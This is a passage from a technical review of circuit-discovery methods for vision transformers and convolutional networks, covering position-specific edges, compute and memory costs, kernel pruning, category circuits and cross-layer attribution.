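The researcher also can't tell what the signal is for, because two different mechanisms look the same in the reduced graph. A head might use the signal in its keys, to find the striped patches and copy something else from them, such as an outline, or in its values, to copy the stripe signal itself to the class token.

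Opposite effects can also cancel. If the stripe signal raises the "zebra" score through one head and lowers it by the same amount through another, patching the shared edge changes almost nothing. EAP has the same problem because the gradient at a shared input is the sum of the gradients through all the heads that read it. Żukowska and colleagues also ran EAP and EAP-IG on the reduced graph, which makes their comparison of methods fair, but effects can still cancel.

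The simplification also changes what a circuit's size means. The 68 edges that ACDC kept for GPT-2 Small's date task are 0.2% of the full graph, but the same connections could make up as much as 3.3% of the reduced graph. A visual circuit measured on the reduced graph may therefore look less compact than a language-model circuit measured on the full one, even if both models use equally few connections.

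### Adding the positions

So far, each edge covers the whole image. It carries one vector for every position, and the search keeps or removes all of them at once. With position-specific edges, a search could keep a connection on the zebra's patches and remove it on the grass.

ViT-B/16, with 16-pixel patches, has 197 positions, and ViT-B/32, with larger patches, has only 50. Giving each position its own edges multiplies the number of edges by 197 in the first model and by 50 in the second.

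| Graph | Position ignored | ViT-B/32, 50 positions | ViT-B/16, 197 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared attention input per layer | 2,041 | 102,050 | 402,077 |
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 | 1,624,550 | 6,400,727 |

These counts are slightly too high because the classifier reads only the class token, so the 157 edges into the output are needed at one position rather than all 197. Counting those edges only at that position reduces the 402,077 to about 371,000.

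All of these edges stay within one position, and information moves between positions only inside the attention heads. To record which patch a head reads from and which it writes to, the researcher has to split the head into pairs of positions. Every position in a vision transformer can attend to all the others and itself, so ViT-B/16 has 197², or 38,809, pairs per head and 5.6 million across its 144 heads. A language model like GPT-2 has about half as many pairs for a sequence of the same length, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

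### Time for patching, memory for gradients and masks

Sequential patching, as in ACDC, takes longer as the number of edges grows, because it needs about one forward pass per edge for every image in the batch. Żukowska and colleagues use 128 images for each class circuit. The estimates below assume a processor that can run 1,000 images per second through ViT-B/16.

| Graph | Edges to test | Time for one circuit |
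|---|---|---|
| Shared attention input, position ignored | 2,041 | 4 minutes |
| Separate inputs, position ignored | 32,491 | 69 minutes |
| Shared attention input, 197 positions | 402,077 | 14 hours |
| Separate inputs, 197 positions | 6,400,727 | 9.5 days |

Skipping nodes with no outgoing edges left would shorten these times, but a study needs many circuits. Żukowska and colleagues mined 20 per class to test stability, and mining that many on the third graph would take about 12 days per class. Even without positions, Syed and colleagues found that scoring every edge of GPT-2 Small by true patching would take too much compute, and they used that method only on a smaller model.

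Gradient methods need no extra passes to score each position separately. With EAP, the researcher leaves out the sum over positions. Storing 402,077 scores takes less than 2 MB.

The activations behind those scores take much more. The vectors in a Base-size vision transformer have 768 numbers, according to *What DINO saw* (2026), so the outputs of all senders for one image take

$$157 \times 197 \times 768 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 95\ \text{MB}$$

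in 32-bit precision. The gradients add 15 MB on the reduced graph, or 269 MB on the full graph with its 445 receivers. For 128 images at once, the full graph would need about 47 GB. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, measured a peak of 73 GB for EAP on GPT-2, which they attribute to loading the whole dataset as a single batch. Smaller batches avoid this because the scores can be added up as the search goes along.

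Position-specific gradient scores are therefore practical to compute, but they may not be accurate enough. Even without positions, EAP was little better than random edge removal on ViT-B. If the scores were accurate enough for the first stage of a hybrid search, and that stage kept 5% of the 402,077 edges, patching the kept edges would take about 43 minutes at the same assumed speed.

Learned edge masks have a harder memory problem because they require keeping all 157 sender outputs and their corrupted counterparts in memory. These take up 190 MB per image, or 6 GB for a batch of 32, before counting what training stores for the backward pass. Most of this memory use is due to the length of the sequence, so even masks that ignore position require it. The sender outputs take up 95 MB for the photograph, compared with only 7.7 MB for a 16-word prompt in GPT-2 Small.

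Edge Pruning already uses a lot of memory on short prompts. Haider and colleagues measured 33 GB on GPT-2. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up automated circuit discovery with lower-precision arithmetic, reports the same figure for Edge Pruning on the name-completion task and 5 GB for its own method. Edge Pruning took about 3.5 hours and PAHQ's method took 22 minutes, although Edge Pruning could get closer to the full model's outputs with enough training.

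Wei and colleagues ran into the same limit with speech models. With edge masks, HuBERT didn't fit on a 24 GB processor, and some models that did fit could handle only one or two examples at a time. By their formula, restricting attention inputs to the current and previous layers cuts the number of masks from 32,491 to 12,403. But the MLP blocks still read from every earlier layer, so all the sender outputs have to be available.

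Masking nodes instead of edges avoids the list of outputs. Haider and colleagues blend each node's clean and corrupted outputs before adding the result to the ordinary running sum. On GPT-2 this took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB, even with masks as fine as individual neurons. ViT-B/16 has 30,929 position-specific senders, about as many as GPT-2 Small has edges, so position-specific node masks look feasible. Haider and colleagues acknowledge one drawback, that the result doesn't show which remaining nodes exchange information. They also tried pruning edges afterward, which took little extra memory because most nodes were already gone.

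### How language-model researchers align positions

Computing a separate score for each position is useful only if the researcher can combine scores from many examples. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for text. Its method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), extends EAP to position-specific edges and to the connections that attention makes between positions.

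They first showed that ignoring position distorts the scores. An edge that scores +100 at one word and −100 at another sums to zero, so a search that sums over positions discards it. An edge with a small effect at every word can also outrank one with a large effect at a single word. To measure the cancellation, they ranked GPT-2 Small's edges on the name-completion task in two ways, taking absolute values either before or after summing over positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different samples of prompts.

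To score an attention connection, PEAP replaces the query, key or value at one position with its corrupted version and recalculates the head's output at the position that receives the information. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient there. Only the head is recalculated, so the whole network doesn't have to run again for each pair of positions. PEAP builds the circuit backwards from the output at the last word, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into a node already in the circuit.

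Prompts are easy to align when they all follow one template. In sentences about how long a war lasted, for example, the starting year always comes at the same position. For prompts that vary in length, Haklay and colleagues define a schema, an ordered list of roles that covers every word. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the role of subject, although one has more words. PEAP adds up the scores of all edges between two roles, averages them over the prompts, and selects a circuit of connections between roles. To test the circuit on a prompt, it maps the roles back to that prompt's words.

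A language model can write the schema. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet sample prompts, and in some runs they also marked the words that most affected the answer, as measured by gradients. The marks helped, and with them the circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas written by people.

PEAP was tested on three tasks with GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 others to evaluate it. Faithfulness was measured by the ratio of the circuit's task score to the full model's, and by how often the two predicted the same next word. On the date task, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. On the other tasks, they matched the model's predictions at much smaller sizes.

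Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted. A circuit that ignores position includes each edge at every position, so in a 12-word prompt one such edge counts as 12. But a factor of 12 doesn't explain reductions of orders of magnitude. The search can also now keep an edge at positions where it helps and remove it where it interferes, which makes more circuits possible.

Position-aware graphs for language models can already be as large as those for images. Haklay and colleagues report an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. Counted the same way, ViT-B/16 would have about 23 million, with 6.4 million within positions and 16.8 million between them. The number of edges therefore doesn't rule out a position-aware gradient search on images, but combining the scores from different photographs is harder.

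### Why photographs have no ready-made roles

Patch 57 might contain the zebra's head in one photograph and sky in the next. The animal may cover 150 patches in a close-up and only five in a distant shot. Only the class token has the same role in every photograph. A photograph and its inpainted copy line up patch for patch, so activation patching works within the pair, but this doesn't help align one zebra photograph with another.

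Schemas don't solve this because they require the same roles in the same order, and the contents of photographs can be arranged in many ways. Even two possible orders caused trouble in text. The recipient's name comes first in half of the name-completion prompts and second in the other half. Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two separate datasets, because the only schemas that covered both put the two names into one role and mixed their signals.

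The simplest way around the problem is to ignore position, as Żukowska and colleagues do. They can then combine any set of photographs, but they can't separate what a head does on the zebra from what it does on the grass or at the class token. Effects at different patches can also cancel out. Inpainting probably limits these problems in early layers, where the grass patches hardly differ between the two versions. It helps less in later layers, where attention has mixed information from across the image.

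Ignoring position could also hide part of the mechanism, because vision transformers use position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows detectors for the bottom of the image in CLIP and in DINOv2, another vision transformer. In one example, such a detector combines with an object detector to form a detector for background there.

Researchers could instead group patches by content, which is the closest equivalent of a schema. The segmentation masks used for inpainting already separate the object from the background. With the class token as a third group, the reduced graph would have 6,123 edges, and each attention head would have nine connections between groups instead of 38,809. This would show whether a circuit uses evidence from the zebra or from its surroundings. It wouldn't separate the zebra's head from its legs, and a patch on the zebra's outline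 would have to go into one group or the other.

Groups that are too broad can make circuits worse. On the date task, a schema that Claude wrote without the gradient marks put all four digits of the starting year into one role. At small circuit sizes, this schema produced less faithful circuits than one that separated the first two digits from the last two. For images, separating the parts of an animal would require part labels or another model to locate the parts, and any errors would carry over into the circuit.

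Analyzing one photograph at a time requires no alignment. Every patch keeps its position, so a researcher can trace a connection from a particular stripe on a zebra to the class token. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* presents circuits for individual images in this way. But a circuit from one photograph may depend on the lighting or the pose, and a position-specific circuit can't simply be tested on another photograph where the zebra stands somewhere else. Comparing circuits across photographs still requires working out which patches correspond.

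### One kernel for every location

Convolutional networks largely avoid this problem. Each edge is a kernel applied across the whole image, so the number of edges doesn't depend on the number of locations. Doubling the image's width and height adds no kernels, but in ViT-B/16 it would raise the number of positions from 197 to 785 and the number of position-specific edges in the reduced graph from about 402,000 to 1.6 million.

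A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, but where its attention heads read from depends on the image. The same head can link an ear to an eye in one photograph and a leg to the class token in another. A convolutional kernel always combines values from the same small neighbourhood. If it links a stripe channel to a zebra channel, it does so in the same way wherever the zebra appears, so a circuit that ignores location loses much less information than it would in a transformer.

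Giving each convolutional kernel a single score for the whole image still loses some spatial information. A kernel can be important on a zebra and irrelevant on the grass around it, and contributions from different places can cancel if the researcher adds them up. Storing the feature maps also takes more memory as the image grows. The number of kernels doesn't depend on image size, but it can be very large. A single layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 262,144 kernels, more than twice the number of position-specific edges in the reduced graph of ViT-B/32.

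## Pruning kernels in convolutional networks

Olah and colleagues drew their car detector as a combination of windows, wheels and car bodies, leaving out all the other kernels that lead into it. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies such a choice and how much of the car detector's response remains without the omitted kernels. They also wanted to trace the windows and wheels back to the pixels, but a diagram of this quickly becomes unreadable unless most of the kernels are removed. Their method adapts pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network so that it takes less computation to run.

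### Reproducing one feature

The feature to reproduce can be any value computed inside the network, but in most of the experiments it is the output of one channel. Hamblin and colleagues look for a small set of weights that makes the channel respond to a set of images as it does in the full network:

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\bar\theta\|_0\le\kappa,\ \ \bar\theta_j\in\{\theta_j,0\}$$

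Here f is the feature, θ the network's weights, θ̄ the circuit's weights and κ the number of weights the circuit may keep. The last condition requires every weight to either keep its trained value or become zero. Engineers who prune a network usually retrain it between deletions so that the remaining weights can compensate for the deleted ones. Hamblin and colleagues rule out retraining because they are looking for a circuit that the network already contains.

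Hamblin and colleagues prune individual kernels. Engineers usually remove all the kernels leading into a channel at once, because that saves more computing time, but a circuit with few kernels, and therefore few edges, is easier to draw and read. Hamblin and colleagues score every kernel and keep the κ kernels with the highest scores.

### ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE

ActGrad works on the map that each kernel produces before the layer adds the maps together. It multiplies each value a in this map by the gradient of the feature at that location. SNIP does the same with the kernel's weights w:

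$$S_{\text{ActGrad}}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\Big|a_{h,w}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\Big|\qquad\quad S_{\text{SNIP}}=\frac{1}{K_hK_w}\sum_{p,q}\Big|w_{p,q}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{p,q}}\Big|$$

H and W are the height and width of the map, and K_h and K_w those of the kernel. Hamblin and colleagues score a kernel on many images by adding up its scores on each image.

FORCE applies SNIP repeatedly. A kernel's importance in the full network may differ from its importance once most other kernels are gone, so FORCE prunes a little, recalculates the scores and prunes again. Hamblin and colleagues used ten rounds, each reducing the number of kernels by the same factor. Going from 12,864 kernels to 13, for example, would mean roughly halving the number each time. Because each round is designed to match the network left by the previous round, the feature can drift away from the original.

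### The link to attribution patching

EAP scores an edge by multiplying the change in what it carries by the gradient at the receiver. In a convolutional layer, the edge carries the kernel's map. If zeros replace the map, instead of values from a corrupted photograph, the change is −a and the score becomes

$$\Delta=\sum_{h,w}(0-a_{h,w})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}=-\sum_{h,w}a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}$$

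The EAP score is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. ActGrad uses the same products but averages their absolute values, while EAP adds them up with their signs. Suppose a kernel's product is +1 on a zebra's flank and −1 on a fence behind it. EAP gives the kernel a score of zero and would drop it, while ActGrad gives it a score of 1, averaged over the two locations.

The original version of ActGrad allowed this cancellation because it averaged over the map before taking the absolute value. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* as a score for deleting whole channels. Hamblin and colleagues moved the absolute value inside the sum when they adapted the score to kernels.

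With this change, ActGrad no longer estimates how much the feature would change without the kernel. Its score, multiplied by the number of locations, is only an upper limit on EAP's estimate. A kernel whose effects always cancel can therefore be included in the circuit. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for reproducing a feature map, because deleting such a kernel could move the response from the zebra to the fence without changing the total.

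ActGrad and SNIP are also closely related. A kernel's map is a linear function of its weights, so the chain rule gives

$$\sum_{p,q}w_{p,q}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{p,q}}=\sum_{h,w}a_{h,w}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}$$

Without the absolute values, the two scores would add up to the same total, which ActGrad splits by location and SNIP splits by weight. SNIP's gradient for each weight already combines all locations, so the effects on the flank and the fence can still cancel.

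With a zero baseline, researchers don't need matched photographs, but the circuit must also include the parts of the network that process evidence from the background, as it must with a plain grey corrupted image. The scores also have the same weaknesses as EAP's linear approximation.

### How small the feature circuits are

Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also fine-tuned a second AlexNet with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero, which lowered its accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. In each model, they picked 60 channels at random from the third convolutional layer onwards and scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two from each class. For each channel, they then built circuits of 13 sizes, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that can influence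 it. They call the share kept "sparsity", so a sparsity of 0.1 means that 10% of the kernels remain.

Each circuit was compared with the full network using the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between the channel's activations in the two. ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE did about equally well, though ActGrad was slightly better at some sizes. All three beat ranking kernels by the size of their weights, even in the AlexNet trained to have many weak kernels. This makes sense because a kernel can have large weights that matter only to other channels.

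The median does not show the large differences between channels. Hamblin and colleagues used ActGrad to extract circuits for all 896 channels in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the penalised AlexNet, every circuit with half the kernels had a correlation above 0.99. With 20% of the kernels or fewer, the correlations varied more and more, although a few channels were still well preserved at 0.1%.

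Some of the smallest circuits failed because pruning left no path from the image to the channel. In the penalised AlexNet this happened to 5.7% of the circuits that kept 1% of the kernels, 29.8% of those that kept 0.5% and 80.7% of those that kept 0.1%. Hamblin and colleagues gave these circuits a correlation of zero. A search that protected at least one path might have found a good circuit of the same size, so the low scores don't prove that none exists.

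Scaling the scores differently also changes the circuit. Gradients can be systematically larger in some layers. When Hamblin and colleagues compared raw scores across layers, circuits with 10% of the kernels kept nearly all the kernels in the first layer. When they rescaled the scores within each layer, the circuits kept only 35% to 60% of the first layer's kernels. Rescaling improved the correlation for some channels and lowered it for others, so the correlation doesn't determine how many early kernels belong in a circuit.

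### A feature drawn with 13 kernels

The smallest circuits can be drawn in full. For channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, Hamblin and colleagues reduced 12,864 kernels to 13, about 0.1%, and the channel's activations still correlated highly with the originals across the 2,000 images. Their diagram shows all 13 kernels, from the pixels to the channel, and an image next to each channel shows what excites it within the circuit.

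The strongest connections in the diagram detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre of the channel's receptive field. The usual picture of what excites the channel in the full network looks much more complicated. The compact circuit is useful here because it suggests a simple explanation that the picture doesn't. But this is a favourable example from an early layer, and most channels didn't keep their function under such heavy pruning.

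### Splitting a channel into smaller circuits

Channel 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of the penalised AlexNet responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Either the two share a visual pattern that people overlook, or the network computes the two responses separately and combines them in one channel.

Hamblin and colleagues tested this by extracting one circuit from image patches of terriers and another from patches of metal cylinders. They measured how far the activations moved from their original values, because correlation is not very informative for a small set of similar patches that all excite the channel. As they pruned, each circuit lost its response to the other category well before its own. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer but increasingly different ones after that. When they mixed the patches and split them at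 random, the resulting circuits were nearly the same and worked equally well on both halves. These results are strong evidence that the channel performs two separate computations, and they found the same pattern in another channel that responds to monkeys' faces and written text.

They also extracted circuits from a channel that detects concentric circles. A circuit extracted from a single arc still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Other circuits inhibited the channel in response to right-angled corners, which would help it distinguish circles from squares. The sets of kernels in circuits for two different arc angles had a Jaccard similarity below 0.1. These results explain more about how the channel works than a high correlation does, because they show which inputs each set of kernels handles.

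### What a correlation with a feature leaves open

A Pearson correlation ignores scale and offset. If a channel's activations on four photographs are 0, 2, 4 and 10 in the full network and 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 2 in the circuit, the correlation is 1. Yet the difference between the strongest and weakest response has shrunk from 10 to 1, and the next layer might no longer react to it. Because Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value of the correlation, a circuit that reverses every response would also score 1. As they note, a researcher can easily recover the original activations by rescaling the circuit's, but the rest of the network can't.

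The correlation also doesn't measure how the feature affects the network's output. A stripe channel could be perfectly preserved and have no influence on whether the network classifies an image as a zebra. This isn't a flaw in the experiment, which set out to explain features rather than outputs, but it means that a correlation of 0.99 with 50% of the kernels can't be compared with a language-model circuit that recovers 87% of a logit difference. Hamblin and colleagues also calculated the correlations on the same 2,000 images they used to choose the kernels.

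A circuit that reproduces a feature exactly may not be the one the network used. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* with a pruning algorithm designed to fail. For each photograph, it removes the least important active neurons of the classifier VGG-16 and spares the inactive ones. Removing an active neuron can switch on an inactive one, for example by lifting an inhibition. When 10% of the neurons were left, about 69% of them had been inactive in the full network on the same photograph. In the better version of a published method that wasn't designed to fail in this way, about 8% of the selected neurons had been inactive in the full network.

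Khakzar and colleagues recommend scoring neurons once, in the intact network, by their contribution to the response. One way is to multiply activation by gradient, which gives inactive neurons a score of zero. ActGrad applies this method to kernels, which gives it some protection against selecting kernels that were inactive in the intact network. FORCE has less protection because it recalculates its scores after removing many kernels.

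Later work also showed that the ranking can change while the feature appears to stay the same. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) fine-tuned AlexNet and ResNet-50 to push a circuit's top-scoring kernels down the ranking. Other parts of the training objective preserved the model's outputs and the picture of what excites the channel. They report that this attack can manipulate these circuits. The fine-tuned network may compute the feature with different kernels, or the scores may have become misleading.

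### From features to whole categories

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended the method to behaviour by extracting a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They score every weight by activation times gradient, targeting the category's output unit, and average over a few images. They describe the score as signed, so pruning starts with the connections that most reduce the category's output. They prune the fully connected layers at the end of the network first and then the convolutional layers, stopping in each case when accuracy falls below a threshold.

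To measure a circuit's accuracy for "zebra", Andrade and Konkle replace the full network's zebra score with the circuit's and leave the other 999 scores unchanged. With a good circuit, "zebra" should still get the highest score on photographs of zebras. But a circuit that gives every image a huge zebra score would also pass this test, so they subtract the false alarm rate, which is how often "zebra" gets the highest score on images without zebras. This brings such a circuit's accuracy close to zero.

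This correction may still be lenient. They chose each circuit using 20 images per category, so 19,980 of the images belonged to other categories. If the false-alarm rate is a share of those images, a zebra circuit could mislabel 200 of them as zebras and lose only one percentage point, even though the set contains only 20 real zebras.

Pruning can also raise or lower the zebra score on every image, which would make "zebra" win too often or too rarely. Andrade and Konkle correct this by adding one fitted number, a bias, to the circuit's output. The bias changes the score equally on all images, so it can change how often "zebra" wins but can't make the circuit better at ranking zebras above horses. They describe no such adjustment for the full network, so the comparison may slightly favour the circuits.

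On 30 new images per category, the circuits reached an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. Their average "sparsity" was 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Andrade and Konkle don't define the term. They describe raising the sparsity as they prune, which suggests it means the share of connections removed, but Hamblin and colleagues, whose paper they build on, use it to mean the share kept. The circuits therefore kept about half the connections on average, either 45.3% or 54.7%.

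Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) had reported much smaller circuits in an earlier abstract, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*. A median of 5% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's accuracy, and accuracy peaked at 188% of the full network's with 13.3% of connections. They suggested that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. But the abstract mentions no correction for false alarms, and removing inhibition would make a unit score highest more often whether or not its category is in the picture. The missing correction probably accounts for at least part of the 188%.

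*Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) presents the latest version of the method. It prunes positive and negative connections separately to keep them in balance, and it sets how much to prune in each layer by how much the pruning reduces accuracy. The resulting circuits are again small, at 6% of AlexNet, and are 2% more accurate than the full network.

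Most of that saving must come from the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers contain only about 4% of AlexNet's 61 million weights, so a circuit could keep all of them and still be smaller than 6% of the network. The circuits kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, the first fully connected layer, where the median connection belonged to three of the 1,000 circuits. AlexNet therefore seems to build most categories from the same early features and separate them late. The circuits' higher accuracy means they don't reproduce all of the network's mistakes, as with the speech circuits that outperformed Wav2Vec 2.0.

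Anani and colleagues extracted circuits of neurons from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which are larger convolutional networks than AlexNet. They judged each circuit by how well it classifies images, including images unlike those used to find it.

### Whole layers and untested graphs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) applied edge attribution patching to a convolutional network, though only as an illustration. The network was a six-layer autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and added noise to the test images. For the patching, they used a zero baseline and took the mean squared error of the reconstruction as the output measure. They gave each layer one score and kept the three highest-scoring layers: layer 1 (0.00058), layer 5 (0.00059) and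 layer 6 (0.00089).

These three layers don't form a circuit that could run alone. If the layers form a chain, everything layer 5 receives has passed through layers 2, 3 and 4, so replacing their outputs with zeros would cut layer 5 off from the image. Cirillo and colleagues didn't test the three layers alone. Even a successful test would reveal little, because it couldn't show which channels within a layer perform the computation or how they connect.

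The scores are also hard to interpret. Summing activation times gradient over a layer measures how quickly the error changes as the layer's whole output is scaled up or down. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling any layer's output up by 1% scales the final image up by 1%, so every layer would get the same score. Differences between layers therefore come from biases or other details of the architecture and don't show where the reconstruction takes place.

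The estimates are also far too small. If one layer's output were set to zero, the network would produce the same picture for every photograph. On CIFAR-10, even the best such picture would have an error of roughly 0.06, but the highest score predicts an increase of only 0.00089. Training pushes the average gradient of the error towards zero, as Molchanov and colleagues point out, so a signed sum over a trained network's activations can be tiny even for a layer the network needs.

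*EXP-CAM* builds a circuit from channels inside the network's layers. It first masks the image down to a few pixels that preserve the classifier's answer, then keeps the most active channels in each layer. It scores the connection between two channels by multiplying the total size of the kernel's weights by the strength of the source channel's activation. The paper states that the resulting circuit is sufficient for the prediction, but reports no test in which the circuit runs alone or the network runs without it. The only example is a drawing of the circuit in ResNet-18 for one photograph of a dog. The classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53 when it was given only the selected pixels, about 5% of the image. This supports the choice of pixels, but it isn't evidence that the circuit is faithful, because the full network produced the answer.

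## Tracing concepts from channel to channel

Hamblin and colleagues started with a channel and looked for the kernels that reproduce it. But a researcher studying how a network recognises cars may not know which channels to start with. Other methods start with example images, such as a hundred photographs of cars, and look in each layer for channels that respond to them and influence one another. Most of these methods don't need a class label, so they can find a circuit for wheels or striped fur even if the network has no class for either.

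### Cross-Layer Attribution

Rajaram and colleagues presented Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA) at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and in a preprint in 2024. The researcher supplies the images, the layers to search and the number of channels k to keep in each layer. For every channel m in one layer and every channel n in the next, CLA calculates

$$A_{mn}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}|a_m(x)|\cdot\frac{\partial\,\|a_n(x)\|_2}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

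Here X is the set of images, a_m(x) is the earlier channel's activation on image x, and ‖a_n(x)‖₂ is the overall size of the later channel's response. The first factor is large if the earlier channel responds strongly. The second is large if a slight increase in that response would make the later channel respond much more strongly. A channel that responds to every car but has no influence on the next layer gets a low score.

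This score is activation times gradient, as in ActGrad, but the target is a channel in the next layer instead of a chosen feature in a later layer. The gradient keeps its sign, so a channel that suppresses the next one gets a negative score and the search skips it. EAP, by contrast, keeps strong inhibitory edges.

To build the circuit, CLA picks the k channels in the first layer with the highest total scores across the whole next layer. In each later layer, it picks the k channels with the highest total scores from the channels just chosen. It then sweeps back through the layers, reselecting the channels that most influence the chosen ones in the next layer. Next it sweeps forward, reselecting the channels most influenced by the previous layer. It stops when the sweeps no longer change the circuit.

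The sweeps can settle on a poor circuit. Suppose k is 1. A wheel channel scores 5 for a car channel and 0 for a road channel, while an asphalt channel scores 2 for the car channel and 4 for the road channel. Asphalt has the higher total, so CLA starts there and moves to the road channel. The backward sweep picks asphalt again because it has the most influence on the road channel. CLA therefore misses the strongest link, from wheel to car. A larger k makes this less likely, but most photographs of cars also show roads, and CLA has no matched photographs without cars to distinguish cars from roads.

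CLA also forces every circuit into the same shape, with a fixed number of channels in each layer and connections between all of them. Rajaram and colleagues list this as a limitation on their poster, along with the need for a well-defined set of images.

They first tested CLA on the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand in InceptionV1. With k set to 5 and 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, CLA recovered the car detector and its three strongest inputs, for wheels, windows and car bodies. Five channels picked at random from the 512 in the inputs' layer would include all three less than once in two million attempts. In all three layers of the search, CLA also found other channels that respond to cars.

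Rajaram and colleagues also tested the car circuit by running the network on photographs of sports cars and replacing the signals along every path in the circuit with signals from a picture of a banana. This changed the network's output more than doing the same to circuits chosen by weight size, by attribution to the car classes or at random.

### CatFish, a dataset with known concepts

Ordinary photographs aren't labeled with the intermediate concepts a network should use to classify them, so Rajaram and colleagues built CatFish, a dataset whose labels combine two known concepts. Each image shows two objects on a plain background, and its label names both, such as "tabby-pajama" or "sportscar-loafer". The dataset uses ten kinds of object in 20 pairs, with 3,000 images of each pair. The researchers fine-tuned InceptionV1 on these images, expecting it to detect the two objects separately and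 then combine them.

To find the circuit for one concept, they ran CLA on 25 images that showed two examples of the same object, such as two tabbies. They then disabled the circuit with a procedure they call "edge pruning". They set the circuit's channels in the first layer of the search to zero, ran the second layer, and restored every second-layer channel outside the circuit to its original value. The only lasting change is that the circuit's second-layer channels receive nothing from its first-layer channels. This procedure is different from the learned-mask method of Bhaskar and colleagues, which has the same name.

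If the tabby circuit is correct, disabling it should lower accuracy on classes that include a tabby and not affect the others. Disabling random channels, or those with the largest weights, had a negligible effect. Disabling the most active channels lowered accuracy on the tabby classes noticeably, and disabling CLA's circuit lowered it much more. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly because the network falsely identified a tabby less often. CLA's channels also differed greatly from the most active ones, which implies that many channels respond strongly to a concept but have little influence on the network's answer.

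The change in the network's wrong answers is better evidence that the circuit is specific to sports cars than the fall in accuracy is. After Rajaram and colleagues disabled the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that includes a loafer. The network still recognized the loafer but not the car, whereas general damage would have affected its recognition of both.

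They also ran CLA on images of whole classes. The tabby-pajama circuit overlapped heavily with the combined tabby and pajama circuits, which suggests that the network builds the class from the two concepts. However, CatFish specifies only the concepts, not the channels that detect them, so it can't be used to check whether CLA found all the right channels or included wrong ones. Its images also have plain backgrounds, so they don't raise the problem of roads in photographs of cars. Rajaram and colleagues used CLA on less artificial images to defend CLIP against misleading text on pictures of traffic lights.

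### Many circuits from one photograph

CLA merges everything the example images have in common into one circuit. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi instead divide the network's response to a single photograph into many circuits. For a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, the flags and the clock.

Each circuit grows from a root, a neuron whose activation on the photograph is among its top 1% across the whole dataset. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means a channel, and in a transformer it means a unit inside an MLP block. From the root, the method looks for connected neurons in the next layer, then for neurons connected to those, until it finds no more. Two scores decide whether a source neuron c connects to a target neuron n:

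$$S_{NS}(c,n)=\frac{\max\big(0,\,a_n-a_n^{-c}\big)}{\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\,a_j-a_j^{-c}\big)}\qquad\quad S_{SF}(c,n)=\frac{|T_c\cap T_n|}{|T_c|}$$

The Neuron Sensitivity Score, S_NS, measures how much the target's activation falls from its normal value, a_n, to its value when the source is set to zero, a_n^{-c}. The index j runs over all the neurons in the target's layer. The Semantic Flow Score, S_SF, compares T_c and T_n, the sets of images that most excite the source and the target.

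Suppose zeroing a stripe channel lowers a zebra channel by 3, a fence channel by 2 and all other channels by a total of 5. The sensitivity scores are 0.3 for zebra and 0.2 for fence. Both might pass the first threshold, which the method sets from the upper tail of the scores. If the stripe channel shares 40 of its top 100 images with the zebra channel and 5 with the fence channel, their Semantic Flow Scores are 0.4 and 0.05. The second threshold is the layer's average. If that is 0.1, only the zebra channel joins the circuit.

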